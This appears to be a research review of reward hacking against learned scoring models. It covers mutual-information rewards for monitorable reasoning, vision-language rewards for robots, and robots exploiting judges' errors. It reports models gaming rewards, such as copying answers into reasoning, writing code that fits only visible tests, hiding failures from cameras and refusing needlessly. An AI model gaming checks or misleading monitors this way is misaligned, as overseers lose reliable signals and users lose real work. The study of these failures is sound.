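The benchmarks don't involve a model guessing the instruction, so the gains come from meeting more requirements. The contrast alone added 10 points on IFEval, and the checks added nearly 8 more. Scores on general reasoning and conversation stayed about the same or improved, so the model didn't satisfy the checkers by writing worse answers. Hong and colleagues ran each configuration only once and didn't tune the number of altered instructions.

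### Copying the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, counted one form of marking directly. They wanted models to write reasoning that another model could read to detect cheating. Their reward compares how probable the final answer is after its own reasoning with how probable it is, on average, after the reasoning from 16 attempts at the same question:

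reward = log [ π(answer | its own reasoning) / average over the 16 attempts of π(answer | that attempt's reasoning) ]

Anwar and colleagues use the model's reasoning in place of the instruction. They divide the mutual-information reward by the answer's length so that long answers don't earn more, cap it, and add it to the task reward. In a coding exercise where the model could cheat by writing code that fitted only the visible tests, it gradually stopped cheating. A language-model judge rated the completeness of its reasoning at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 1.67 after the same training without the mutual-information reward.

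A model could also increase this reward by copying its answer into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found no such gaming in their main experiments, so they made this strategy easier to discover. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA for 500 steps with prompts that revealed how the grading worked.

| Reward | Prompt | Reasoning contains the answer at least twice | Judged deliberate gaming | Correct answers |
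|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ordinary | 0.6% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| Task | Explains the other reward and how to exploit it | 2.0% | 0.0% | 89.8% |
| Mutual information | Ordinary | 3.8% | 0.1% | 81.6% |
| Mutual information | States that predictable answers earn reward | 55.1% | 0.9% | 91.3% |
| Mutual information | Explains the reward and how to exploit it | 26.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% |

Anwar and colleagues emphasise that deliberate gaming was rare and that the mutual-information estimate changed little. But copying can act as a marker without being deliberate, and it became common when the model had both the reward and a hint. The detailed explanation produced little copying without the reward. The estimate was about a quarter higher under the prompt that caused the most copying than under the ordinary one (0.064 against 0.051). The copying didn't reduce accuracy, though, since both hinted runs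 answered more questions correctly than the run without a hint.

The reward compares attempts, which limits what a model can earn by copying its answer into its reasoning. If all 16 attempts reach and copy the same answer, that answer is about equally probable after each attempt's reasoning, and the reward is close to zero. A model that always answers correctly therefore earns almost nothing, while attempts that disagree can earn up to log 16 before the adjustment for length. Anwar and colleagues looked for artificially varied answers and found no sign of them. In a separate arithmetic experiment, which also rewarded the model for reasoning that a monitor rejected, the run with by far the highest mutual information did badly at the arithmetic.

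## Does scoring against alternative instructions catch wrong behaviour?

Comparing instructions should be most useful when an agent does the wrong task competently. A robot that puts the cup in the sink when told to put it on the shelf has still grasped the cup, carried it and set it down, so its raw score for "shelf" may be fairly high. Its score for "sink" should be higher, and dividing the "shelf" score by it should reveal the mistake. Experiments with visual rewards and mathematical reasoning show that whether this works depends heavily on the scoring model.

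### Early results with CLIP

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on a reward very close to the contrastive one. CLIP compares the current image with the true instruction and with other instructions from the same environment, and a softmax over the cosine similarities gives the posterior probability of the true instruction. If that probability exceeds a threshold θ, the agent earns 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it earns 0. The paper drew the alternative instructions at random from tasks that were achievable in the environment and kept them fixed, so that the same image always received the same reward.

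The threshold θ removes some of the incentive to exaggerate, because an agent gains nothing by making its instruction more obvious once the posterior has passed θ. The threshold doesn't stop the robot arm's odd gesture, because the gesture's posterior of 0.98 passes any threshold that the completed task passes with 0.82.

The agents started from random weights and never received the true reward. In a simulated house they had to find, lift or move named objects, and on an emulated Android phone they had to open named apps. True success rose with CLIP's reward, although a gap remained between the two. Larger CLIP models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, gave more accurate rewards and better agents. On the phone, the wording "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP was trained on captions, which describe what a picture shows.

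Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget, meaning that true success never fell while the reward kept rising. This is encouraging, but opening an app is an easy case, because a screen that shows the calculator both identifies the instruction and proves that the agent carried it out. They didn't train an agent on a reward without the alternative instructions, so we can't tell how much the comparison contributed. Their definition of reward hacking would also miss an agent that got better at its task while making some rewarded mistake more often.

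Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, compared the goal with a neutral description instead of other tasks. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline was "a humanoid robot". Their reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖ α · proj(v) + (1 − α) · v − t_g ‖²

v is the image vector, t_g is the goal's text vector, and proj(v) is the point nearest to v on the line through the goal and baseline vectors. At α = 0 the formula is the plain cosine. At α = 1 only the image's position along that line affects the score, so features it shares with every picture of a humanoid robot have no effect.

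This comparison penalises overshooting, which the contrastive posterior rewards. In the earlier example of two text vectors with a cosine of 0.8, the image vector with the highest possible posterior, 0.998, had a cosine of only 0.32 with its own instruction. If the other text is the baseline, this formula at α = 1 gives that image 0.77, which is less than the 0.80 for a perfect match with the baseline and the 1 for a perfect match with the goal.

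In practice the baseline made little difference. Without it (α = 0), a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, with a 100% success rate. On images of kneeling, the baseline brought the reward closer to human labels, mostly for the smaller CLIP models. It didn't fix the three poses the humanoid had done badly on (hands on hips, arms crossed and standing on one leg), and stronger baseline settings made the results worse. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing.

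### Wrong answers as alternatives

The clearest evidence in favour of the comparison comes from mathematics. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, wanted to grade each step of a written solution without human graders. For a question q with the correct answer A and M wrong answers B₁ … B_M, a step s earns

r = [ log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q) ] − averageₘ [ log p(Bₘ | q, s) − log p(Bₘ | q) ]

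where p is a language model's probability for an answer. The left bracket is how much the step raises the probability of the correct answer, and the right one is how much it raises the probability of wrong ones. A step like "now I'll state the result" might make every well-formed answer more probable, and the subtraction cancels that. The wrong answers are plausible ones, mostly sampled from the model itself.

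Lee and colleagues used these rewards as labels to train a smaller model to grade steps. They measured the grader's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one (0.5 for guessing). They also had it choose the best of eight solutions to problems from MATH500, a standard test set.

| Labels based on | AUROC | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.419 | 41.6% |
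| Wrong answers only | 0.725 | 40.8% |
| Both | 0.765 | 50.4% |

The grader did worse than guessing when it used only the correct answer. Lee and colleagues call this reward hacking, because a step can make the correct answer more probable without being sound. Adding a single wrong answer for comparison fixed the problem, and using two or four gave similar results. But they only graded steps and chose among finished solutions, and never trained a model to maximise the reward. The experiment therefore shows better discrimination, but not how an agent trained to maximise the reward would behave. The comparison was also easier than it would be for robot rewards, because the designers already knew the correct answer and "12" and "15" are easy to tell apart.

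### The wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a mistake that comparing instructions should catch. A simulated robot arm is told to "open the middle drawer" of a three-drawer cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The robot succeeds if it opens the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. If it fails and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, Luo and colleagues count a wrong-object failure. They read both distances from the simulator, which the scoring model has no access to.

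The robot's policy is a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Reinforcement learning then ran for 40 rounds of 126 episodes each. At the end of each episode, a frozen scoring model received eight images and the instruction, and its raw score was the reward.

The main scoring model was Robometer, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters that estimates whether a robot has completed its task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, had trained it on over a million trajectories and had tried to prevent this kind of mistake. They repeatedly took two trajectories with different instructions and taught the model to assign zero progress to one trajectory when it was paired with the other's instruction. An earlier model, RoboReward, often gave a real robot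 the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. The robot reached 55% success with RoboReward and 85% with Robometer.

Luo and colleagues tested both models, with the simulator's own measure of task completion as a control. The table gives the change over training in percentage points.

| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
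| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

The starting policy, the task and the training algorithm were the same in every row, so the extra wrong-object failures come from the reward. All five Robometer runs and all three RoboReward runs showed the increase. The success rate improved steadily, so a designer who watched only that measure would have missed the problem.

The trained policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm in a matching set-up, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of trials before reinforcement learning, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure. The difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies was 14.2 points, with a wide 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points.

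Applying a threshold to the score didn't help. Liang and colleagues recommend ending an episode once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer episodes, the probability exceeded 0.6 in 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-object failures. Training with the full recommended recipe raised wrong-object failures by 11.1 points and success by only 5.7 points.

### An accurate score overall

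Robometer looked like a good judge by the usual measure. On the starting policy's episodes, its AUROC for successes against failures was 0.850. But 352 of the 424 failures were ordinary ones in which the robot achieved little, and these are easy to recognise. The overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC = 0.17 × (successes against wrong-object failures) + 0.83 × (successes against other failures)

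= 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer was therefore barely better than guessing at distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures. It was worse than guessing with a second starting policy and a different drawer layout. Across almost 21,000 episodes from that policy and policies trained from it, Robometer's AUROC for this distinction was 0.372, although its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

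### Subtracting the other instruction's score

The obvious fix is to have Robometer also score each episode against the upper-drawer instruction, then subtract that score from the original one. Luo and colleagues tried this on 3,584 stored episodes from the starting policy and six trained policies, keeping the images and changing only the instruction. The scores are averages.

| Instruction given to Robometer | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
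|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" (true) | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "Open the bottom drawer" | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Middle minus top | −0.068 | +0.017 |

In the successes, the robot had opened the middle drawer, but Robometer scored them higher for opening the top one. The subtraction therefore leaves successes with a negative reward and wrong-object failures with a slightly positive one. The AUROC between the two falls from 0.583 with the true instruction alone to 0.191, so a random success gets a higher reward than a random wrong-object failure only about one time in five.

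The other rows suggest why. The cup instruction brings every score close to zero, so Robometer's score does depend on the kind of task the instruction describes. But it seems to depend little on which drawer the instruction names, because both columns score highest for the bottom drawer, which defines neither outcome. Most of the score reflects something like "a drawer has been opened". Subtracting the scores cancels this common, reliable part and leaves a small bias that happens to favour the wrong outcome.

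Division gives the same order. When the middle and top drawers are the only candidates, the posterior for the true instruction, calculated from the averages, is 0.48 for successes and 0.51 for wrong-object failures. With the cup as the only alternative, the figures are 0.98 and 0.97. Robometer can easily reject the cup, but this does not help identify which drawer moved.

RoboReward had the same weakness. When the instruction was "open the top drawer", it gave an average score of 4.91 out of 5 to episodes that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to episodes that opened the top drawer.

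Luo and colleagues only rescored stored episodes. They trained no policy on the difference, so what an agent would learn from it is unknown.

### Which outcomes become more common

A simple rule explains why successes and wrong-object failures rose together, and it also gives a prediction for the subtracted score. Suppose training maximises the average reward r minus a KL penalty with weight β. The best possible policy then reweights the trajectories that the starting policy π₀ already produced:

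π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp( r(τ) / β )

Luo and colleagues call this an exponential tilt. When the penalty is strong, the policy changes only slightly, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average over all trajectories, even if success has a higher average reward.

Before training, Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all episodes together 0.32. Both outcomes were well above average, because most episodes were ordinary failures with low scores. The early growth of each outcome is proportional to its frequency times its lead over the average:

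successes: 0.172 × (0.64 − 0.32) = 0.055

wrong-object failures: 0.141 × (0.61 − 0.32) = 0.041

Under the rule, about 57 of every 100 episodes that stop being ordinary failures should become successes and 43 should become wrong-object failures. In the runs, the split was nearly even. The rule can't be exact here because it only reweights existing behaviour, while training also creates new behaviour.

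Successes average −0.068 on the difference between the two instructions' scores. Unless ordinary failures average even lower, successes are below the overall average, and under the rule, training on the difference would make them rarer. A robot that does nothing and scores near zero under both instructions would get a higher reward, on average, than one that opens the right drawer.

With a weak penalty, the policy concentrates on whatever scores highest, and success can fall. Luo and colleagues saw this when they froze the network and trained only a small selector, which chose one of 24 fixed sequences of random noise to start the robot's movements. In one run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 test episodes, and successes fell from 12 to 4. The same selector reached 54 successes when it trained on the simulator's measure. Across 26 such settings, the rule's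 predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes.

### A check before training

The rule needs only episodes from the starting policy, so a designer can apply it before training. The designer runs that policy, labels each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them with the proposed reward. The reward is suspect if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the episodes they could replace. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 episodes for this check, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

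On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other episode. In the second task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. But here the starting policy chooses a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaces stacking the target. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube it was.

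Luo and colleagues predicted that Robometer would teach the wrong behaviour only when the near-red decoy stood in that favoured position. With the decoy there, training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. When they swapped the cubes, training eliminated decoy stacks and brought success to 88%. A designer who had tested only the swapped arrangement would have concluded that Robometer could identify the correct cube. In a third arrangement, the target stood in the less favoured position and training alternated between near-red and blue decoys. Robometer could distinguish the blue cube from the target, and because the policy chose the same position whichever decoy was present, this was enough to teach the policy to choose the target in both cases.

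The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. The check still needs labels, which a simulator can supply. For a real robot, a person can supply them by watching a few hundred videos.

### Changing the picture instead of the words

Luo and colleagues found a fix that also relies on a comparison but changes the images instead of the instruction. After each episode, they copy the simulator's state and return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. Then they render the eight images again and give them to the same Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show both drawers closed, so there is nothing left to reward.

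| Task and reward | Average score, wrong object | Average score, episodes it could replace | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

The re-rendered reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points, about as much as the simulator's own measure did. It also raised success from 19% to 82% in the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong. On the real robot, policies trained in simulation with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on plain Robometer. Both sets of policies succeeded about as often. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back didn't help, so the gain comes from resetting the objects.

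Luo and colleagues tried a cruder version that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The starting policy had moved another drawer by at least that much in 85 of its 88 successes.

The re-rendered reward needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects that each instruction names. That list is short for "open the middle drawer" but hard to write for "tidy the kitchen". The reward would also be wrong for a task in which the robot first has to move an obstacle that the instruction doesn't name, because the re-rendered images would show the obstacle back in its original place.

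With outcome labels, a much simpler scoring model is enough. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer episodes that the simulator labelled as successes or failures. They compared three rewards, starting from the second policy.

| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Classifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × classifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

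Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no measurable improvement. But the classifier has learned only one task, and every new instruction would need its own labelled episodes. A general scoring model was supposed to save that labelling work.

### Telling the alternatives apart

The drawer scores suggest a simple test for whether subtraction will help. Take two instructions, a and b, and a trajectory that completes each of them, τ_a and τ_b. When the agent's instruction is a, the subtracted score ranks τ_a above τ_b only if

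s(τ_a, a) − s(τ_a, b) > s(τ_b, a) − s(τ_b, b)

Rearranged, this becomes

s(τ_a, a) + s(τ_b, b) > s(τ_a, b) + s(τ_b, a)

To pass the test, the two matching pairs of trajectory and instruction must have a higher total score than the two mismatched pairs. Robometer fails for the middle and upper drawers, where its average scores total 0.679 + 0.602 = 1.281 for the matching pairs and 0.747 + 0.619 = 1.366 for the mismatched pairs. The test for the contrastive posterior is the same, but uses products instead of sums. Passing it doesn't rule out exaggeration or the odd gesture, since neither trajectory in the test includes them.

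Liang and colleagues had run a larger version of this test, scoring successful videos of unfamiliar tasks under every instruction in a sample. Robometer separated matching from mismatched pairs better than the other models they tried. This is compatible with the drawer result because their training pairs came from across the whole dataset. Two trajectories with different instructions would usually have differed in scenery too, so the model could often have matched each one to its instruction without working out which object the instruction named. For example, pairing a drawer instruction with a video of someone lifting a cup does little to test whether the model can tell one drawer from another.

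Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder examples, in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene. Adding mismatched instructions alone may not be enough. The training data in *RoboReward* (2026) included wrong and near-miss examples, made by giving successful videos new instructions and by cutting videos short, but the model still confused the drawers.

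Footage of real failures generally helps. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, adapted Robometer with failures from four sources: a robot arm guided by hand, a robot policy's own attempts, people doing the task themselves, and a simulator. They then used the adapted models, together with a human label for success, in reinforcement learning on a real robot. Average success over three tasks was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the adapted versions. The original did particularly badly at stacking cups. Some cups were already stacked at the start, so it scored the task as about half complete before the robot had moved anything, and training with its scores cut success from 45% to 5%.

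Training on more failures didn't always improve the model. Adapting Robometer on ten of the policy's attempts per task improved its rankings, but using twenty made them worse than with no adaptation, although the longer training may be the cause. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy on stored videos only loosely predicted success in reinforcement learning, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.24 over 15 cases, neither statistically significant. They didn't collect the failures to teach the model to tell similar objects apart, so we don't know whether training it to do that would fix the drawer problem.

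Alternatives are therefore hard to choose. Distant ones, like picking up the cup, are easy for the scoring model to reject, but they don't catch a robot that opens the wrong drawer. An alternative that catches this mistake has to closely resemble the true instruction, and the scoring model is most likely to be wrong about close alternatives. Larger models may distinguish instructions that Robometer and RoboReward confuse, but Luo and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters. A designer can check whether a particular model distinguishes the instructions by scoring a few videos of each outcome under each instruction before training.

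## How do agents exploit mistakes in the scoring model?

A robot can earn reward because the scoring model misjudges what happened, for example by mistaking a shut drawer for an open one. Unlike exaggeration or signalling, this would not work on a more accurate model. Most of the evidence comes from robots and vision-language models that trained on a score for a single instruction. Those rewards don't compare instructions, so the evidence covers the raw scores that go into a contrastive reward but not the comparison itself.

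### Why training finds the errors

A scoring model that is usually right can still make a bad reward. Suppose it recognises every success and wrongly accepts one failure in 100. If the robot succeeds half the time, about 99% of the rewarded episodes are real successes. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about ten of every eleven rewarded episodes are failures, and training makes the robot more likely to repeat whatever it did in those failures.

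The error rate doesn't stay at 1% either. Training reinforces the failures that the scoring model accepts, so the share of failures it accepts can climb towards 100% even though the model hasn't changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a gap between the distribution of outputs the reward model learns from and the distribution the optimised policy produces. The policy may produce outputs that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, so high accuracy on held-out examples from that data guarantees little about accuracy on the policy's outputs.

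*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and separated them by use. An average error rate is acceptable when a checker filters recordings or ranks finished policies, because the behaviour was not produced by searching for high scores. When the checker is used as a training reward, one rare region of wrong scores is enough to ruin it if the policy can get there. The survey found that robotics researchers had hardly measured this problem. Its literature search ended in July 2026, before Luo and colleagues published their drawer experiments.

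Research on language models is more advanced. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that earlier experiments showed the gap between the learned and true rewards growing predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Text can also mislead language-model judges. Wan and colleagues cite a search that found inputs that a leading reward model scored highest but should have rejected.

### A shut drawer that scored five out of five

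*RoboReward* documents three scoring errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots. The model scored each episode from 1 to 5. In the first, the robot was supposed to pull out a drawer, but the gripper slid off to the side and the drawer stayed shut. The model scored this episode 5. In another episode, the robot did open the drawer, but the model scored it 2. In the third, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel, and the model scored the episode 5 even though the robot was apparently still holding the monkey in the air.

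The researchers then asked the model to describe each video. It described the scene well, including the words "Green Beans" on a can in the background. But for the shut drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and dragging the box. For the open drawer, its description ended with the gripper "ready to grasp". The researchers suspect that the model uses partial evidence to guess a typical sequence of events instead of following what moved.

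They also trained a real robot arm on these scores, on scores from their own RoboReward model, and on a person's judgments. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The robot learned much less from Gemini's scores than from a person's, though Gemini's scores did not make it worse. Successes that Gemini missed may explain some of the difference, since they weaken the training signal without giving the robot anything to exploit.

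Errors like these become more common as tasks get more delicate. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared how three robot reward models and people ranked the same real episodes. For picking up and placing objects, the models' rankings matched people's on 72 to 77% of pairs. For tool use, they matched on 52 to 62%. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the predicted rewards kept rising. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data. They trained no policy on these rewards, so their figures don't show how often a robot would exploit the errors.

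### Rising reward without a single success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg. The reward was a yes-or-no verdict from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over five runs, the predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often classified the task as complete while the arm was still picking up the nut, and it classified some real successes as failures.

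They then kept the model unchanged and reworded its instruction. A second model proposed new wordings, and the procedure kept those that led to fewer mistakes on three expert demonstrations, giving nearly all the weight to avoiding false successes. In a task with a can, the model accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips under the original wording. Under the best new wording it accepted none, but it recognised only 68.8% of the finished ones, down from 100%. Some of the chosen wordings described the scene incorrectly. For instance, one might call a blue stick red because the model perceived it as red.

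Policies trained with the new wordings did better on most tasks, and on some they came close to policies trained on the true reward. So part of the problem was a vague instruction, which is easy to fix. But the demonstrations contain only competent behaviour, interrupted at various points. Even if a new wording makes the scoring model reject every unfinished clip from an expert, the model could still accept something that only a robot in training would do.

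### Forty tasks with only a judge

The largest test comes from *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), which trained robots on 40 tasks, such as opening a window, pressing a button and inserting a pipe, in four simulation suites and on a real arm. Every robot began with random movements and had no demonstrations and no true reward, only a model's running estimate of task progress.

SOLE-R1's developers compared their 8-billion-parameter scoring model with several general-purpose and specialised ones. At each moment, SOLE-R1 looks at the first frame and the most recent ones, writes down what has changed, and gives a progress score from −100 to 100. Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, seven with GPT-5 and five with Gemini 3 Pro. With the specialised models, including Robometer and RoboReward, robots had almost no success outside one simulation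 suite. In that suite, robots using the best specialised model passed 40% success on four tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

A low success rate alone doesn't show whether a robot exploited errors in the judge's scoring. Schroeder and colleagues therefore plotted perceived success, the highest progress score the judge gave, against true success, the highest true reward the robot reached. If both are low, the judge correctly scored the task as unfinished but gave the robot too little guidance. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot found behaviour that the judge overrated. GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mainly in this second way, often with high progress scores and almost no true success. In most of SOLE-R1's failures, both measures were low.

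They also watched 100 episodes, spread across all the methods, and gave each failure one main cause.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't tell an object's state from a partial view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Credited a scene that merely looked close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
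| Saw a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Each column probably rests on a few dozen episodes at most, so the differences among the three general models mean little. SOLE-R1 differs from them by much more. The general models mistook an object hidden behind the gripper for a lifted one, or a gripper close to an object for a firm grasp. Robots learned to arrange the camera or the objects to cause these mistakes. One of the two cameras was on the robot's wrist, so moving the arm also changed the judge's view.

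SOLE-R1's resistance to exploitation seems to come largely from its training data. Schroeder and colleagues made simulated videos by inserting random actions into expert demonstrations, so the model trained on real mistakes and recoveries labelled with the correct progress. A version trained only on expert videos, some of them partly reversed, was much easier to exploit, and robots learned to hover near the target or hide the failure from view. Removing the general training in spatial reasoning also increased exploitation. Removing the written reasoning instead made the scores flatter and noisier, and robots mostly failed for lack of guidance.

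SOLE-R1 tends to give low scores when its view is unclear. This makes it harder to exploit, but it also withholds the credit for near misses that an agent needs early in training. With SOLE-R1, 16 of the 40 tasks were still below 50%, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can exploit its remaining errors.

### Does a more accurate scorer solve it?

RoboReward found that a reward model's accuracy on stored episodes predicts how well a robot will learn from it. The correlation was 0.83 across versions of a reward model in simulation. Real robots also learned better with RoboReward 8B, which had an average error of 0.67 points on the paper's five-point benchmark, than with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which had an average error of 0.91.

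The 40-task experiment doesn't fit this pattern. GPT-5 had a larger benchmark error than RoboReward 8B (0.81), yet robots trained from scratch with its rewards learned more tasks. One reason may be that RoboReward gives a single score at the end of an episode, which is little help to a robot that moves at random. The starting policy probably matters too. The robots in the RoboReward experiments had already learned from demonstrations, so most of what they did resembled the videos in the benchmark. A robot that starts from random movements rarely succeeds by accident, and it spends much of its training in situations that no benchmark of ordinary attempts includes.

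This suggests that a goal-inference reward would be safer for improving a competent policy than for teaching a new one. Even then, stored episodes from the starting policy would have to substitute for episodes that training hasn't produced yet.

### Separating new failures from old ones

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate cheating that models learned during training from cheating they already did before it. The models answered questions about images, and their main task was to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. Qwen3-VL, a much larger model with 235 billion parameters, judged the answers but took no part in training on this task.

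They report four measures:

- **Reward hacking rate:** the share of the trained model's answers that the judge classifies as reward hacking.
- **Newly rewarded failure rate:** the same share, counting only the cases where the trained model earned more reward than the model it started from.
- **Reward-oracle gap:** the average change in answer quality over training, with each answer scored from 0 to 10.
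- **Worse rate:** the share of answers whose quality fell.

In several settings the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall hacking rate, so failures were concentrated where the reward had gone up. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures. The measure doesn't quite prove this, because it compares rewards without checking whether the earlier answer was already bad. A model that refused needlessly before training, and afterwards refused in a format that earned more, would still count towards the newly rewarded failure rate. The fall in quality is better evidence, with the smallest model's answers losing 0.98 points on average under the crudest reward.

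That reward checked only the form of the answer and favoured refusals. A second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A third added keyword checks on whether the answer mentioned the right things in the image, and a penalty for invented details. The table gives the hacking rate by model size, in billions of parameters.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
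| Form and reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Form, reference answer and image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but with the crudest reward 54.9% of the largest model's answers still became worse. The image check was meant to reduce hacking but slightly increased it at every model size, because a model could pass the check by naming objects without using the image properly. On questions about charts, where a vision-language model did the checking, adding the image check reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues credit the better checker, and they may be right, but the change of task could also explain the reduction.

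Ambiguous requests also raised the hacking rate, from 42.6% to 48.1% for the smallest model with the crudest reward. A similar problem could arise with a goal-inference reward when two instructions are hard to tell apart. But most of Yao and colleagues' rewards were simple rules that didn't use the image, so their results are better evidence about careless checks in general than about models that misread a video.

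### Images of nothing

People knew well before vision-language models that a search can find images a classifier gets badly wrong. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from arbitrary images, altered them at random, and kept the alterations that raised a network's confidence in some label. This produced static and abstract patterns that the network labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence, although people did not see those objects in them.

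Some of the patterns contained a trace of the object, such as yellow and black stripes for a school bus. The search only had to find features that separated a school bus from the other labels, so wheels and windows were unnecessary. This resembles the robot arm's odd gesture. "School bus" may even be the right label for yellow and black stripes when a network must choose from a fixed list, but it would be a mistake to read the network's confidence as a sign that there is a bus.

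The 2018 theorem on ReLU networks later partly explained these mistakes. The newer robot experiments show that a policy can search for images that fool the scoring model without anyone intending it to. A robot can't set each pixel, so it doesn't produce static. The images that fooled GPT-5 were ordinary views of a failed attempt, taken from an unhelpful angle.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple. CLIP, the model used to compute several of the rewards in the earlier experiments, classified the apple as an iPod. It had learned to connect pictures of things with their written names, and the note influenced its classification more than the apple's appearance did.

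A reward based on CLIP could inherit this weakness. A phone agent told to open the calculator might type "calculator" into a search box and stop. Later models also read text in a scene. In the video with the can of beans, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 read a small printed label correctly but was wrong about whether the drawer had moved. The text was evidently easier for it to see than the drawer's movement, but that doesn't establish that a label would have changed its score.

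Whether a label causes an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a robot arm is told to put a cup on the shelf, but leaves it on the table and holds up a card that reads "shelf". A high score for "shelf" is an error if the score is supposed to measure where the cup ended up, but correct if it is supposed to identify the instruction, because the card openly signals what the instruction was.

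The presence of a word that was already in the room, however, shouldn't affect the posterior over instructions. If the edge of the shelf has "SHELF" printed on it, the word is there whatever the instruction was. A model that raises its score because the word is there is wrong about both the cup and the instruction.

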